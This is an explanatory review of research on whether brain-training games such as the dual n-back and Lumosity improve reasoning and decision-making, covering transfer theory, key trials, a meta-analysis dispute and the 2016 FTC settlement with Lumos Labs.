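# Do brain-training games improve reasoning and decision-making? The evidence on transfer

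## What transfer means and how it is tested

Brain training is the practice of simple mental tasks, usually computer games, to improve abilities that people use elsewhere. A typical game asks the player to remember a sequence of positions or switch quickly between two instructions, and it becomes harder as the player improves. Nintendo brought brain training to a mass market in 2005 with *Brain Age*, which together with its sequel sold about 34 million copies in roughly ten years. On its web page for a later version, Nintendo told customers that the training could improve their ability to make predictions and decisions.

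Psychologists disagree about such promises. In October 2014, more than 70 psychologists and neuroscientists signed an open letter objecting that there was no compelling evidence that brain games reduce or reverse cognitive decline. Two months later, 133 scientists and therapists replied with a letter citing dozens of randomised trials that found benefits in everyday life. In *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?*, Simons, Boot and colleagues (2016) reviewed the studies that the companies and their supporters cite. In their view, few people doubt that practice makes a player better at the game, and the dispute is over what else improves.

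Suppose a woman plays a memory game for a month and can now recall nine positions instead of six. She might also do better at a different memory game, at pattern puzzles, or at working out whether a positive medical test means she is ill. Each of these is a separate claim and needs an explanation of why practice on the memory game would change performance on the other task.

Psychologists use "transfer" to mean improvement on an unpractised task caused by practising a different one. Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the trained one, such as a different memory test after memory training. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with the trained one, such as better reasoning or school results after memory training. The claims in brain-game advertising depend almost entirely on far transfer.

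### Two theories of why practice would spread

The older theory, which goes back to Plato's *Republic*, treats the mind as a set of general capacities, such as memory and concentration, that exercise strengthens. Educators call it formal discipline, and for centuries it was used to justify a classical education. The American psychologist William James tested it on himself in an 1890 experiment that Simons and colleagues describe. He memorised 158 lines of a Victor Hugo poem at 50 seconds a line, spent many days learning Milton's *Paradise Lost* by heart, and then memorised another 158 lines of the Hugo at 57 seconds a line. James admitted that he was tired the second time. When four students repeated the exercise, two became faster and two did not.

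Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth ran stricter tests, reported in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901). In one experiment, people practised marking every printed word that contained both an e and an s, and took tests on marking other kinds of words before and after. In another, people estimated the areas of rectangles and were told the true area after every guess. After one to two thousand guesses, they had become much more accurate with rectangles. They then estimated the areas of other figures without being told the answers, and improvement was smaller when the shape was different. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that "spread of practice occurs only where identical elements are concerned" in both tasks. On this view, known as the common-elements theory, the subjects had acquired particular habits rather than a stronger general power of estimation, and a habit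 helps with a second task only if that task also calls for it.

One subject did not show the usual advantage for familiar shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth thought this person had noticed a constant error in the training guesses and formed a habit of correcting for it. Someone who knows they tend to guess too low can add a little to any guess, whatever the shape. So the theory allows wide transfer, provided that what is learned applies widely.

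The experiments on areas involved only six people, very few for so broad a conclusion, but later work mostly agrees with it. The National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) describes a student who practised recalling strings of digits until he could remember far more than the usual seven or so, partly by reading them as running times (3591 became a mile in 3:59.1). When the experimenters gave him letters instead, he could recall only about seven. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) draw the general prediction that near transfer should be common and far transfer rare. For example, learning analytic geometry should help with calculus because the two overlap, but there is no clear reason why learning Latin sentence structure should.

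The theory's weak point is that nobody has settled what counts as an element, so theory alone cannot rule out far transfer. Thorndike thought that learning Shakespeare's sonnets should help a person memorise Bible verses, yet James had taken the lack of any such benefit between poems as evidence against general capacities. Simons and colleagues suggest that the two theories may differ mainly in scale, since a large enough "element" looks much like a small capacity. They also cite a 1916 classroom study that fits formal discipline fairly well. Biology students who practised describing leaves and flowers later did better than textbook-only students at drawing a nonsense figure from memory.

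### How far is far

Researchers also disagree about where near transfer ends. Simons and colleagues count a gain on a second working-memory task as relatively near transfer. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a systematic review, classifies the more comprehensive working-memory tests as far transfer, though its author knew of no official method for deciding between near and far. The term "far transfer" can therefore refer to quite different results in different papers.

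Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed this sort of confusion for a century of unresolved argument. They replaced the single near-to-far scale with nine dimensions. Three describe what a person transfers: the kind of skill (from a fixed routine to a general principle), the kind of change in performance (such as greater speed or a better approach), and the demand on memory, which is lighter if somebody tells the learner which skill to use. The other six describe how much the new setting differs from the old one. The table applies those six to three tasks a person might face after practising a number-memory game alone in a laboratory.

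| | Recalling letters in reverse order | Solving pattern puzzles | Interpreting a positive medical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Memory for symbols | Abstract shapes | Medicine and probability |
| Place | Same laboratory | Classroom | Clinic |
| Time since training | Same afternoon | One week | One year |
| Purpose | Experiment | School-style test | Decision about treatment |
| Social setting | Alone | Alone | With a doctor |
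| Form | Computer screen | Paper | Conversation |

The letters are near on every row, the clinic is far on every row, and the puzzles are mixed. Most published tests of far transfer are like the puzzles. They change the content of the task, but people still take them in a quiet room, after a short delay, knowing they are being tested. A gain on such a test would be far transfer in knowledge domain, but it wouldn't show whether training helps in the clinic. Barnett and Ceci concluded that estimating one effect size for far transfer as a whole is misguided. Researchers who pool brain-training studies have still calculated such averages, which are most informative when the tests behind them are alike.

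### Intelligence and rational thinking

Brain games usually aim to improve working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate a small amount of information for a few seconds. People use it, for example, to multiply 17 by 6 in their heads. The hope is often that this will also raise fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. Psychologists usually measure fluid intelligence with pattern puzzles such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker picks the shape that completes a grid.

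Good judgment involves other skills, including reasoning under uncertainty, resisting known biases, and combining information from several sources into one judgment. Reasoning under uncertainty includes calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated person is 70% confident in each of a set of claims, about 70% of them prove true. One known bias is confirmation bias, which leads people to look for evidence that supports what they already believe.

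*What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) includes a problem that shows how easily such judgments go wrong. A virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every infection but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus? The correct answer is about 2%. Among 1,000 people, the one infected person will test positive, along with about 50 of the 999 healthy people. Only about 1 in 51 people who test positive therefore has the virus. The most common answer is 95%, which ignores the base rate, meaning how common the virus is.

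Keith Stanovich has long argued that intelligence tests miss this kind of thinking. The tests contain no such problems, but the same underlying ability might still drive success at both, so he and Richard West examine the correlations. Scores on tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate with intelligence at roughly .20 to .35, which means the two share between 4% and 12% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Myside bias, the habit of weighing evidence in favour of one's own side, is almost unrelated to intelligence in university samples. University students vary less in intelligence than the general population, which lowers any correlation with it, but Stanovich and West report that even after correcting for this, the correlations are low enough that many intelligent people could reason badly.

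They give two reasons why clever people do. One is a reluctance to think past the first answer. If a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many students at highly selective American universities say the ball costs 10p, when it costs 5p. The other is missing knowledge. A person who has never learned to consider base rates will get the virus problem wrong however large their working memory is.

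A reviewer of Stanovich's book in Times Higher Education's *Book of the week* argued that the gap between intelligence and rationality would close if schools taught and tested rationality, because the people who now do well on intelligence tests would do well on rationality tests too. That may be right, and it would weaken the case for treating rationality as a separate trait. But it gives little support to brain games, because the improvement would come from teaching.

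### Capacity training and rule training

Two kinds of training aim to improve judgment. Capacity training is practice meant to strengthen a general mental ability, in the hope that everything depending on it improves. Rule training teaches a principle of good judgment, such as looking for disconfirming evidence, and gives practice in applying it.

Capacity training is a modern form of formal discipline. It can improve judgment only if three things happen: the game enlarges working memory itself and doesn't just teach tricks for the game, the larger working memory improves reasoning, and the better reasoning improves actual judgments. A correlation between two abilities does not show that training one will improve the other. Simons and colleagues point out that inductive reasoning (finding the rule behind a series) and spatial reasoning are moderately correlated, yet training either one does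 not improve the other. Even near transfer is ambiguous evidence that working memory itself has grown. As *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* explains, a gain on a similar memory test could come from a strategy that suits both tests, with no improvement in the underlying ability.

Rule training fits the common-elements theory better, because the rule is the element that the tasks share. "Ask how common the condition is" applies to a virus test, a fraud alert and a smoke alarm, even though these look very different. But a rule helps only if the learner thinks of using it. *Transfer*, a review written for biology teachers, divides the process into steps: recognising that something learned earlier is relevant, recalling it accurately, and applying it to the new case. Students who have studied energy in chemistry often fail at the first step when energy comes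 up in biology. If training could enlarge working memory, learners could use the extra capacity without first recognising that it was relevant.

### How a trial measures transfer

In the standard experiment, participants first take a pretest on tasks that the training does not include. Researchers then randomly assign them to training or to a comparison group. After some weeks, everyone takes a post-test on the same tasks or on parallel versions.

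Studies need a comparison group because people usually do better the second time they take a test, even without training. A passive control group takes the tests but receives no training, which controls for this practice effect and for anything else that happens between the tests. It does not control for the attention trained participants get from the experimenters, or for their wish to see their time rewarded. An active control group spends similar time on another activity that the researchers do not expect to produce the effect, such as crosswords or educational films. Ideally, that activity would match the training in everything except the component being tested, but psychologists disagree about how often it does.

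Researchers compare results across different tests using a standardised effect size, written d or g (g is adjusted slightly for small samples). It is the difference in average scores between groups, or between two times of testing, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average.

Suppose every group starts with an average of 20 on a puzzle test with a standard deviation of 5 points. After a month, the trained group averages 24, a passive control group 22 and an active control group 23. The trained group gained 4 points from pretest to post-test, or d = 0.8, which looks large. It gained 2 points more than the passive group, or d = 0.4, but only 1 point more than the active group, or d = 0.2. That last difference would put the average trained person ahead of about 58% of the active group. The training is the same in all three calculations,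 so a reported effect size means little unless the reader knows what was compared.

Small effects also need large trials to detect them. Sala and colleagues found a median of about 20 people per group in the studies they collected. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. For an effect of 0.3, the same chance requires around 175 people per group. Effects on judgment would be even harder to detect. Suppose a game did raise intelligence by 0.3 standard deviations and, generously, that Stanovich and West's correlation of .20 to .35 was entirely due to intelligence causing better reasoning. Reasoning would then be expected to improve by 0.3 multiplied by that correlation, or about 0.1 standard deviations at best, and a simple comparison of two groups would need nearly 1,600 people in each to detect that reliably.

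## The dual n-back memory task and fluid intelligence

Much of the modern case for capacity training is based on one game, the dual n-back. In 2008 a team led by the psychologist Susanne Jaeggi reported that playing it for a few weeks raised scores on tests of fluid intelligence. Lumosity and other commercial programs added the task, and other laboratories tried to replicate the result.

### How the task works

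In an n-back task, the player follows a series of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one n steps earlier. The dual version runs two series at once. Every three seconds, a square appears in one of eight positions on the screen while a voice speaks one of eight letters. The player presses the left key if the position matches, the right key if the letter matches, both keys if both do, and nothing otherwise. Here are six steps of a dual 2-back:

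| Step | Square | Letter | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | K | None |
| 2 | Bottom right | T | None |
| 3 | Top left | R | Left key (same position as step 1) |
| 4 | Middle left | T | Right key (same letter as step 2) |
| 5 | Top left | R | Both keys (same position and letter as step 3) |
| 6 | Top left | M | None |

Step 6 can mislead the player because the square is in the same position as in step 5, but only a match with step 4 counts. The player has to remember the last two position-letter pairs in order, compare the new pair with the older of the two, then drop the older pair and add the new one. In a 4-back, the player has to remember four positions and four letters.

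The game adapts to the player. In the version Redick, Shipstead and colleagues used in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (2013), a block of 2-back has 22 steps and lasts a little over a minute. If the player gets more than 90% right on both squares and letters, n goes up by one for the next block. If they get less than 70% right, it goes down by one. The player therefore spends most of a session, which has 20 blocks and takes at least half an hour, close to their limit.

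People hope that dual n-back training will raise fluid intelligence because fluid intelligence correlates with working memory. Redick and colleagues estimate that the two share about half of their variation. Since the other half is not shared, working memory could improve a good deal without any effect on intelligence.

### The 2008 experiments

In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues had young adults play the dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. Each training group had its own passive control group. Everyone solved pattern puzzles before and after the training period.

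The trained groups improved more on the puzzles than the controls. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training accounted for 7% of the variation in intelligence scores at the post-test. The gain also seemed to grow with the number of training days, which the researchers called a dosage effect. They concluded that people can raise their fluid intelligence without practising the tests themselves.

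A dose effect would be good evidence that the training caused the gains, but the groups differed in more than the number of training days. Redick and colleagues point out that these were really four separate experiments. The 8-day groups took an 18-item version of Raven's matrices, while the others took a 29-item German test called the BOMAT. The 19-day groups solved many more BOMAT problems than the 12-day and 17-day groups, but they also had 20 minutes instead of 10.

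The groups were also very small, some with only seven or eight people. Neither the 8-day nor the 12-day training produced a significant gain. Redick and colleagues thought that only the 17-day experiment resembled the published average, with two groups that start level and end far apart. They also found details in Jaeggi's doctoral dissertation that the article had not reported. The 8-day experiment had included an active control group, which practised simple reaction-time tasks, and the 19-day groups had taken more tests. The trained group gained on some of these tests, showed no advantage on others and did worse than the controls on one. With so few people and so many tests, chance alone could produce a few gains.

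Jaeggi's team fixed several of these problems in a 2010 follow-up, which Redick and colleagues also describe, but the comparison group was again passive. Everyone who trained did 20 sessions, and all participants took both puzzle tests. The 25 people who played the dual n-back improved on Raven's matrices by d = 0.98, against 0.10 for the 43 untrained controls. On the BOMAT they improved by 0.49 and the controls by 0.29, a difference that was not significant. If fluid intelligence had risen by almost a full standard deviation, the gains on two tests of the same kind should have been more similar.

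### Trials with an active control group

Redick and colleagues designed their trial to address the two main gaps, which were the lack of an active control group and the reliance on one kind of puzzle. Of the 73 people in the final analysis, 24 practised the dual n-back for 20 sessions, 29 practised a visual search game for 20 sessions, and 20 did no training. In the search game, players had half a second to find a letter F among Es and Ts and then reported which way it faced. The display became more crowded as they improved. The researchers chose this task because earlier work with more than 500 people had found that working memory does not predict skill at visual search, so the game could be as demanding as the n-back without training the same ability.

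All participants took 17 tests before training, after 10 sessions and after 20. Eight measured fluid intelligence, including word analogies and number series as well as pattern puzzles. The rest covered multitasking, working memory, vocabulary, general knowledge and speed. The experimenters did not tell participants that they were in a training study or should expect to improve.

The n-back players improved at the game, from an average n of 2.3 to 4.1, but they gained no more than the other groups on any of the 17 tests. The result was the same when the researchers compared them only with untrained people, the comparison that had favoured training in 2008. The researchers also found no sign that the extra training between the tenth and twentieth sessions improved test scores.

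Two of the tests come fairly close to everyday judgment. In one, people read a short passage and chose the conclusion that had to follow from it. In the other, they watched moving aircraft on a display and used their position, heading and speed to decide whether particular planes would come too close to each other. Scores did not improve on either test, although the passage test is weak evidence because many people were already near the top score before training.

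This trial also has limits. The researchers first assigned people so that the groups had similar multitasking scores, and only later assigned some at random. They had to exclude 36 people whose training would have run into a semester break. They calculated that they had a better than 95% chance of detecting a medium or large effect, which the earlier papers had led them to expect, but they could have missed a small one.

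Ten of the 23 n-back players who answered a survey said the study had changed how they carried out daily activities, compared with five of 49 in the other two groups. One wrote that it had helped them memorise orders at work. The researchers did not measure daily activities, so they could not rule out such changes. But beliefs like these might also lead a trained person to try harder on a difficult puzzle.

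Other trials with active controls had similar results. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of a game about tracking moving objects. Both groups kept their skill at their own game for at least six months, but neither improved on anything else. *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults* (Lawlor-Savage and Goghari, 2016) tested 57 people aged 30 to 60, an age group that earlier trials had mostly skipped, and found no gain in fluid intelligence after five weeks.

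### Pooling the n-back trials

If the true effect is small, single trials will keep missing it, but combining them may reveal it. Au, Sheehan and colleagues (2015), a team that included Jaeggi, combined 20 studies of n-back training in healthy adults aged 18 to 50. Their meta-analysis found a small but statistically significant gain in fluid intelligence (g = 0.24), equivalent to between three and four points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15.

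Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme then published a critique. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Training of intelligence*, they objected that the meta-analysis had omitted eligible studies, ignored differences between groups at the pretest, and not properly separated active from passive control groups. They estimated the effect at 0.13 overall and 0.09 for studies with active controls, which was not significantly different from zero. Au, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2016) answered each point in *There is no convincing evidence that working memory training is NOT effective*, and some of the objections held up better than others.

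The critics' charge that the analysis omitted studies was mostly wrong. They named three studies. One repeated data from a study already in the analysis, and another lacked the figures needed to calculate an effect. The third did not use n-back training, yet the critics included it in their own analysis, where its 173 participants and slightly negative result lowered their average.

The objection about pretests is sound in principle. Suppose a trained group goes from 22 to 23 points on a puzzle test while the controls go from 20 to 22. A comparison of final scores would favour training, even though the controls improved more. But when Au and colleagues recalculated their result using gains instead of final scores, it barely changed for this set of studies, going from 0.241 to 0.239.

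They traced the gap between 0.24 and 0.13 to other decisions, mainly how each side counted comparisons. Au's team had 24 and the critics had 39, because the critics used some control groups several times. One study had three n-back groups and an active control group that practised remembering spatial sequences. Au's team excluded that control group on the grounds that its members were also training working memory. The critics counted it three times, once against each n-back group. Au's team has the stronger argument here, because three comparisons with the same people are not three independent results.

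The critics have a stronger case on control groups. All sides find that the benefit shows up mainly in studies with passive controls, and the Psychonomic Society's article describes a separate reanalysis in which the studies with active controls gave positive evidence for no transfer. Au and colleagues reply that nobody randomly assigned studies to one kind of control group. Studies with passive controls were more often run outside the United States and paid participants less, either of which might affect the results. They also note that if expectations explained the benefit, people in active control groups should improve more than people in passive ones. Across the studies, active control groups gained less than passive ones (0.08 versus 0.28). In the four studies that had both kinds of control group, the difference was close to zero (–0.02).

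That last comparison is the fairest, because it holds the laboratory and the tests constant, but it is imprecise. Its standard error of 0.15 means the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from about –0.31 to 0.27, a range that includes an expectation effect as large as the whole reported benefit of training. The critics' figure of 0.09 is also imprecise, with a range of roughly –0.07 to 0.25, which includes both zero and 0.24. According to the Psychonomic Society article, comparisons with active controls may understate what training does, because almost any task hard enough to serve as a convincing placebo will use working memory to some extent.

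In *Divergent Research Methods Limit Understanding of Working Memory Training*, Pergher, Shalchy and colleagues (2020), including Jaeggi, argue that nobody should draw strong conclusions from pooling these studies. They reviewed 57 n-back experiments and found that 49 used a training method no other experiment shared. Some ran one series of items and others two, and the score a player needed to move up a level varied. The experiments used 122 different transfer tests in total. This is a fair objection to the negative verdicts, but it applies equally to the estimate of 0.24.

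The dispute matters less for judgment than its intensity suggests. Even if n-back training does raise fluid intelligence by 0.24 standard deviations, the correlations that Stanovich and West reported between intelligence and probabilistic reasoning imply that such reasoning would improve by at most about 0.08 standard deviations.

### Two years of practice

Perhaps the training was too short. Watrin, Hülür and Wilhelm (2022), in *Training Working Memory for Two Years*, argue that people use their working memory all day, so a few extra hours are unlikely to change it. They cite a review that found a median training time of eight hours. They had 112 German pupils, who were in ninth grade at the start, train for about an hour every two weeks over two school years, or roughly 40 hours. Another 113 pupils took only the tests at the beginning and end. The training used three tasks: an n-back with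 positions on a grid, adding to and subtracting from several digits held in mind, and keeping track of the alphabetical order of a growing set of letters.

They measured fluid intelligence with three tests (verbal reasoning, algebra word problems and sequences of figures) and used a statistical model to estimate the ability behind them. This addresses a weakness of the 2008 experiments. A score on any one test also reflects skill at that kind of test and some luck, and a researcher with only one test cannot separate these from the ability itself. With three tests, the researcher can use the correlations between scores to estimate what the tests have in common, which psychologists call a latent factor.

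Suppose that training raises scores on the figure test by six points and leaves the other two scores unchanged. If the shared ability had grown, all three scores should have risen, each in line with how strongly it depends on that ability. The model would therefore fit the pattern badly, and the pupils would more likely have learned a skill specific to figure sequences. The average of the three scores would still rise by two points, which could be mistaken for a rise in intelligence.

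The trained pupils improved greatly on the tasks they practised. Their n-back accuracy rose from 50% to 77%, while the controls' rose from 56% to 62%. The trained group's advantage was d = 2.37 on the factor common to the three memory tasks, but a non-significant 0.08 on fluid intelligence. Fluid intelligence test scores rose by 7.3 percentage points in the trained group and 6.5 in the controls, about what one would expect from pupils who were two years older and taking the tests a second time. Training did not improve knowledge of science, the humanities or social science either.

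The huge gain on the memory factor may be misleading because Watrin and colleagues built that factor from the tasks the pupils had practised. Improvements in three separate skills could therefore have looked like growth in a single ability. The researchers favour the explanation that the pupils learned to use the same capacity more efficiently. The study included no memory tasks that the pupils had never practised, so it could not test whether capacity itself had grown.

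The comparison was not randomised and the control group was passive. Of the 196 pupils who signed up for training, 43% are missing from the final analysis, compared with about 18% of the controls. These flaws do little to explain why no benefit appeared, because they would normally make training look better than it is. The pupils who stick with it for two years are probably the keener ones. A defender of n-back training could more plausibly argue that one session a fortnight, at a difficulty that doesn't adapt to the player, is quite unlike 20 sessions in a month or so. Even 225 pupils are also too few to rule out an effect of 0.1 or 0.2.

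### Do some people benefit?

The strongest defence of n-back training is that it improves reasoning in some people, even if it doesn't in the average player. Anja Pahor, Aaron Seitz and Susanne Jaeggi ran three randomised trials with nearly 500 people, published in 2022. According to *Who benefits from brain training, and why?*, a university news story carried by the Association of American Universities, people who improved more on an n-back task they had not practised (near transfer) were more likely to improve on abstract reasoning puzzles too. Some players master the game with tricks that don't help with other tasks, and the researchers think these players are unlikely to improve at reasoning. Other studies averaged them together with people who showed near transfer, which could be why the average results looked so poor.

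This is a claim about mediation: training improves memory for similar tasks (near transfer), and this in turn improves reasoning. It partly fits the trial record. If 40% of players showed near transfer and gained half a standard deviation in reasoning, while the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.2 standard deviations, which small trials would sometimes detect but usually miss.

The researchers randomised who got the training, but nobody can randomise who shows near transfer, so near transfer could predict far transfer even if the training did nothing for reasoning. If half the players arrived at the post-test rested and willing to make an effort, and the other half arrived tired and bored, the rested half would do better than before on both the new n-back task and the puzzles. Near transfer would then predict far transfer very well, although neither would be due to a larger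 working memory. People who learn quickly from any kind of practice could produce the same pattern.

In Redick and colleagues' study, people who improved more at the visual search game also tended to improve more on verbal reasoning, although the researchers had picked the game because it should not train working memory. The correlation was no longer significant when they removed one person. When they split the n-back players into those who had improved more and less at the game, neither half gained more in fluid intelligence than the untrained group, but with 12 people in each half this is weak evidence.

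There is also evidence of near transfer without far transfer. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) trained people on complex span tasks, which involve remembering a list while doing something else between the items. Participants improved on similar tasks with different materials but not on fluid intelligence. This was a different kind of memory training, so the result does not directly refute Pahor, Seitz and Jaeggi, but it makes it hard to believe that near transfer is generally enough to produce far transfer.

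In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to two versions of the game, one of which reliably produces more near transfer (improvement on unpractised memory tasks), and check whether that version also improves reasoning more. Such a trial would have to be large. In 2022 the same team was recruiting for a project on various forms of brain training and hoped to reach 30,000 people.

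## Commercial brain-training games tested on reasoning and choices

Someone who plays only the dual n-back can get better at it by learning tricks that work in no other game. Commercial programs offer dozens of different games, partly to make it harder to improve this way. Several trials have tested whether such programs improve reasoning, and a few have tested whether they improve decision-making.

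### The BBC trial

In 2010 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues published a six-week online trial of volunteers recruited through a BBC television programme. According to Scientific American's *No gain from brain training*, 11,430 people aged 18 to 60 completed it. One group practised reasoning, planning and problem-solving. A second group practised short-term memory, attention, visuospatial skills and mathematics, the usual targets of commercial programs. An active control group looked up answers to obscure questions on the internet.

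The first group is the most relevant to judgment because its members practised reasoning directly. They could have become better at other reasoning tasks even if their working memory had not improved. They got better at the tasks they practised, but Owen said there were "absolutely no transfer effects". Neither they nor the other groups improved their general abilities, as measured by separate tests of memory, reasoning and learning.

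The sample was large enough to detect effects well below 0.1 standard deviations, so sample size cannot explain the result, though too little training might. Hardy, Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Enhancing Cognitive Abilities with Comprehensive Training*, object that the BBC volunteers trained less than half as much on average as the participants in their own trial, and that nobody had tested the two BBC programs before. *Online games training aging brains* also criticises the low compliance. These are reasonable objections to the conclusion that no brain training works, but they do less to defend short, casual practice, which is how many people use these games.

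*A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* (Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer, 2019) covered 60,222 people in two internet studies. Those who had chosen to use brain-training programs did no better on tests of working memory, reasoning and verbal ability than those who did not. Because these studies were not experiments, they could have missed a real benefit if people who worry about their memory are more likely to take up brain training.

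### Lumosity's own trial

The strongest evidence in favour of a commercial program comes from Lumos Labs, the company that makes Lumosity. Hardy and colleagues, who included company researchers and co-founder Michael Scanlon, randomly assigned 9,919 people to do either Lumosity training or crossword puzzles for about 15 minutes a day, five days a week, for ten weeks. The main analysis covers 4,715 people who took seven tests before and after the ten weeks. None of the tests was among the 49 training games.

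On a combined score with a standard deviation of 15, the Lumosity group gained 5.2 points and the crossword group gained 2.1. After adjustment for starting scores, the difference was 2.8 points, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The researchers report an effect size of d = 0.255, based on a model-adjusted standard deviation of about 11 points. With the original standard deviation of 15, the effect size is about 0.18.

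Results for reasoning were mixed across the separate tests. The Lumosity group had its largest advantage (d = 0.25) on arithmetic, where people answered sums written in words, such as "four plus two", as fast as they could. Its advantage on matrix puzzles was 0.11, but the crossword group improved slightly more (by 0.08) on grammatical reasoning, which involves judging confusing statements quickly and accurately. If Lumosity had strengthened reasoning in general, it should have helped with both kinds of reasoning test. Hardy and colleagues suggest that practice at finding words might help with a language task. That is a plausible common-elements explanation, but a similar one could account for Lumosity's gains, because a program full of timed games may make people faster at timed tests.

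The choice of participants is a more serious problem. All of them had opened a free Lumosity account and used the program on at least three days in their first week, and they received a six-month membership for finishing. *A Systematic Review of Commercial Cognitive Training Devices* advises caution about the results for this reason. People who have just signed up for brain training may well expect more from it than from crosswords, and be disappointed to get crosswords instead. Crosswords would be a good comparison for the general public, who expect about as much benefit from them as from brain games, according to *Computerized Cognitive Training by Healthy Older and Younger Adults*.

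About half of the people assigned to a group never took the final tests. The dropout rate was similar in both groups, which makes serious bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. People who trained on more days improved more, and this relationship was stronger for Lumosity than for crosswords. But the number of training days wasn't assigned at random, so the people who trained most often may simply have been the most motivated.

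The trial is still decent evidence that Lumosity users improve a little more than people who do crosswords on some short tests. It did not test decision-making. Its evidence about everyday life came from a questionnaire, in which the Lumosity group reported larger improvements in concentration, but also in anxiety and mood.

### The 2016 settlement

Lumos Labs, the company behind Lumosity, had promised much more in its advertising. In January 2016, four months after the trial appeared, it agreed to settle charges of deceptive advertising brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The company had advertised that 10 to 15 minutes of training three or four times a week could help users reach their "full potential in every aspect of life". According to the FTC, it also claimed that scientific studies had proved that the training helped users at work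 and in school and protected them against dementia. It had not disclosed that some of the customer testimonials on its website came from contests with prizes such as a free iPad.

Lumos Labs paid $2 million of a $50 million judgment, and the order suspended the rest because of the company's finances. The order also required the company, Scanlon and the former chief executive to have competent and reliable scientific evidence before making further claims about real-world performance, age-related decline or other health conditions. Later that year, the public broadcaster KQED reported that a smaller company, LearningRx, had agreed to pay $200,000 over similar charges.

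The settlement doesn't show scientifically whether the games work, because the FTC needs only "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law to issue a complaint, and the parties settled without a trial. The FTC objected that the company lacked evidence for the benefits it advertised, but the games could still produce small gains on cognitive tests. Entis (2017) reports in *Brain Games Don’t Work* that the company later made a similar distinction on its website, saying more research was needed to connect better test scores with everyday tasks.

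### Lumosity and choices about money

Caryn Lerman, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, chose Lumosity for her own trial because it had outperformed crosswords, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017). She and her colleagues wanted to know whether it could make people less impulsive. People with better working memory tend to be more willing to wait for a larger reward, and similar regions at the front of the brain are active during memory tasks and such choices. If training strengthened those regions, it might also change people's choices.

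*No Effect of Commercial Cognitive Training on Brain Activity, Choice Behavior* (Kable, Caulfield and colleagues, 2017) reports results for 128 adults aged 18 to 35, split evenly into two groups. Both groups were to play at home for 30 minutes, five times a week, for ten weeks. One group played 23 Lumosity games, which adapted to the player's skill. About 27% of the games they played targeted working memory and 15% problem-solving. The other group chose freely among 40 ordinary video games, which did not adapt to the player from one session to the next.

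The researchers tried to give both groups similar expectations. They told everyone they were studying how "certain types of computer games" affect the brain and decisions, made the same weekly phone calls to both groups and paid everyone $5 per session. They had also screened out unreliable participants by having everyone play the ordinary games for a week beforehand.

Before and after the ten weeks, participants made two kinds of choices in a brain scanner. The first was between $20 today and a larger amount later, such as $40 in a month. The researchers assumed that a delayed reward is worth

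value today = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay in days and k is the person's discount rate. A higher k means less patience. At the start, the average participant had a k of about 0.016, which makes $40 in roughly two months worth the same as $20 now.

The second kind of choice was between a certain $20 and a chance of more, such as a 50% chance of $40. The researchers calculated the value of each option as the probability of winning multiplied by the amount raised to a power, α. Someone with an α of 1 cares only about the average payoff, and a lower α means more caution. The participants' average α was about 0.67, so a typical person would have wanted a 50% chance of about $56 to give up the certain $20.

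On average, people in both groups were as patient and as cautious in their choices after ten weeks as before, and the scans showed no difference between the groups in how brain activity changed. The Lumosity players got better at the Lumosity games. Both groups also improved by similar amounts on separate tests of attention, working memory, self-control and mental flexibility. The Lumosity group was ahead on working memory halfway through, but by the end the two groups were almost level, with averages of 54.9 and 54.7 correct out of 60.

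The improvement on these tests was probably a practice effect. The researchers later recruited another group, who took the tests three times without any training, and the 29 people whose results they analysed improved about as much. This comparison gives no reason to think that either kind of game helped, although it was not randomised and the later group had only a week between tests.

In an earlier trial of 27 people in treatment for stimulant addiction, those who did working-memory training became more patient, which was the result Kable and colleagues were hoping for. A control group that saw the same tasks with the answers supplied did not become more patient. Kable and colleagues accept that training may do more for people with addictions, or that a program with more memory exercises might work better, but such a small trial is weak evidence for either possibility.

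Lumos Labs, which had given the researchers free access to the program, disputed the result. A spokesperson said the study had "a much narrower scope, focusing on risk sensitivity in young adults", according to IBTimes UK's *Waste of money?*. That is a fair reply to the headline of the Society for Neuroscience's press statement, *Brain Training No Better Than Video Games at Improving Brain Function*, which did not mention that the participants were young and healthy. But it understates the scope of the study, which also measured patience, brain activity and five cognitive abilities.

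The point about age is partly fair, but most trials with older people have been disappointing too. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, 103 healthy older adults used either a commercial app or an active control activity for three months. The app users improved at the tasks they had practised but gained no advantage on other tests. *Evidence for Narrow Transfer after Short-Term Cognitive Training in Older Adults* (Souders, Boot and colleagues, 2017) compared training games with word and number puzzles in 60 people and found little transfer. *Online games training aging brains* does report a modest improvement in inductive reasoning, but none in working-memory span or divided attention.

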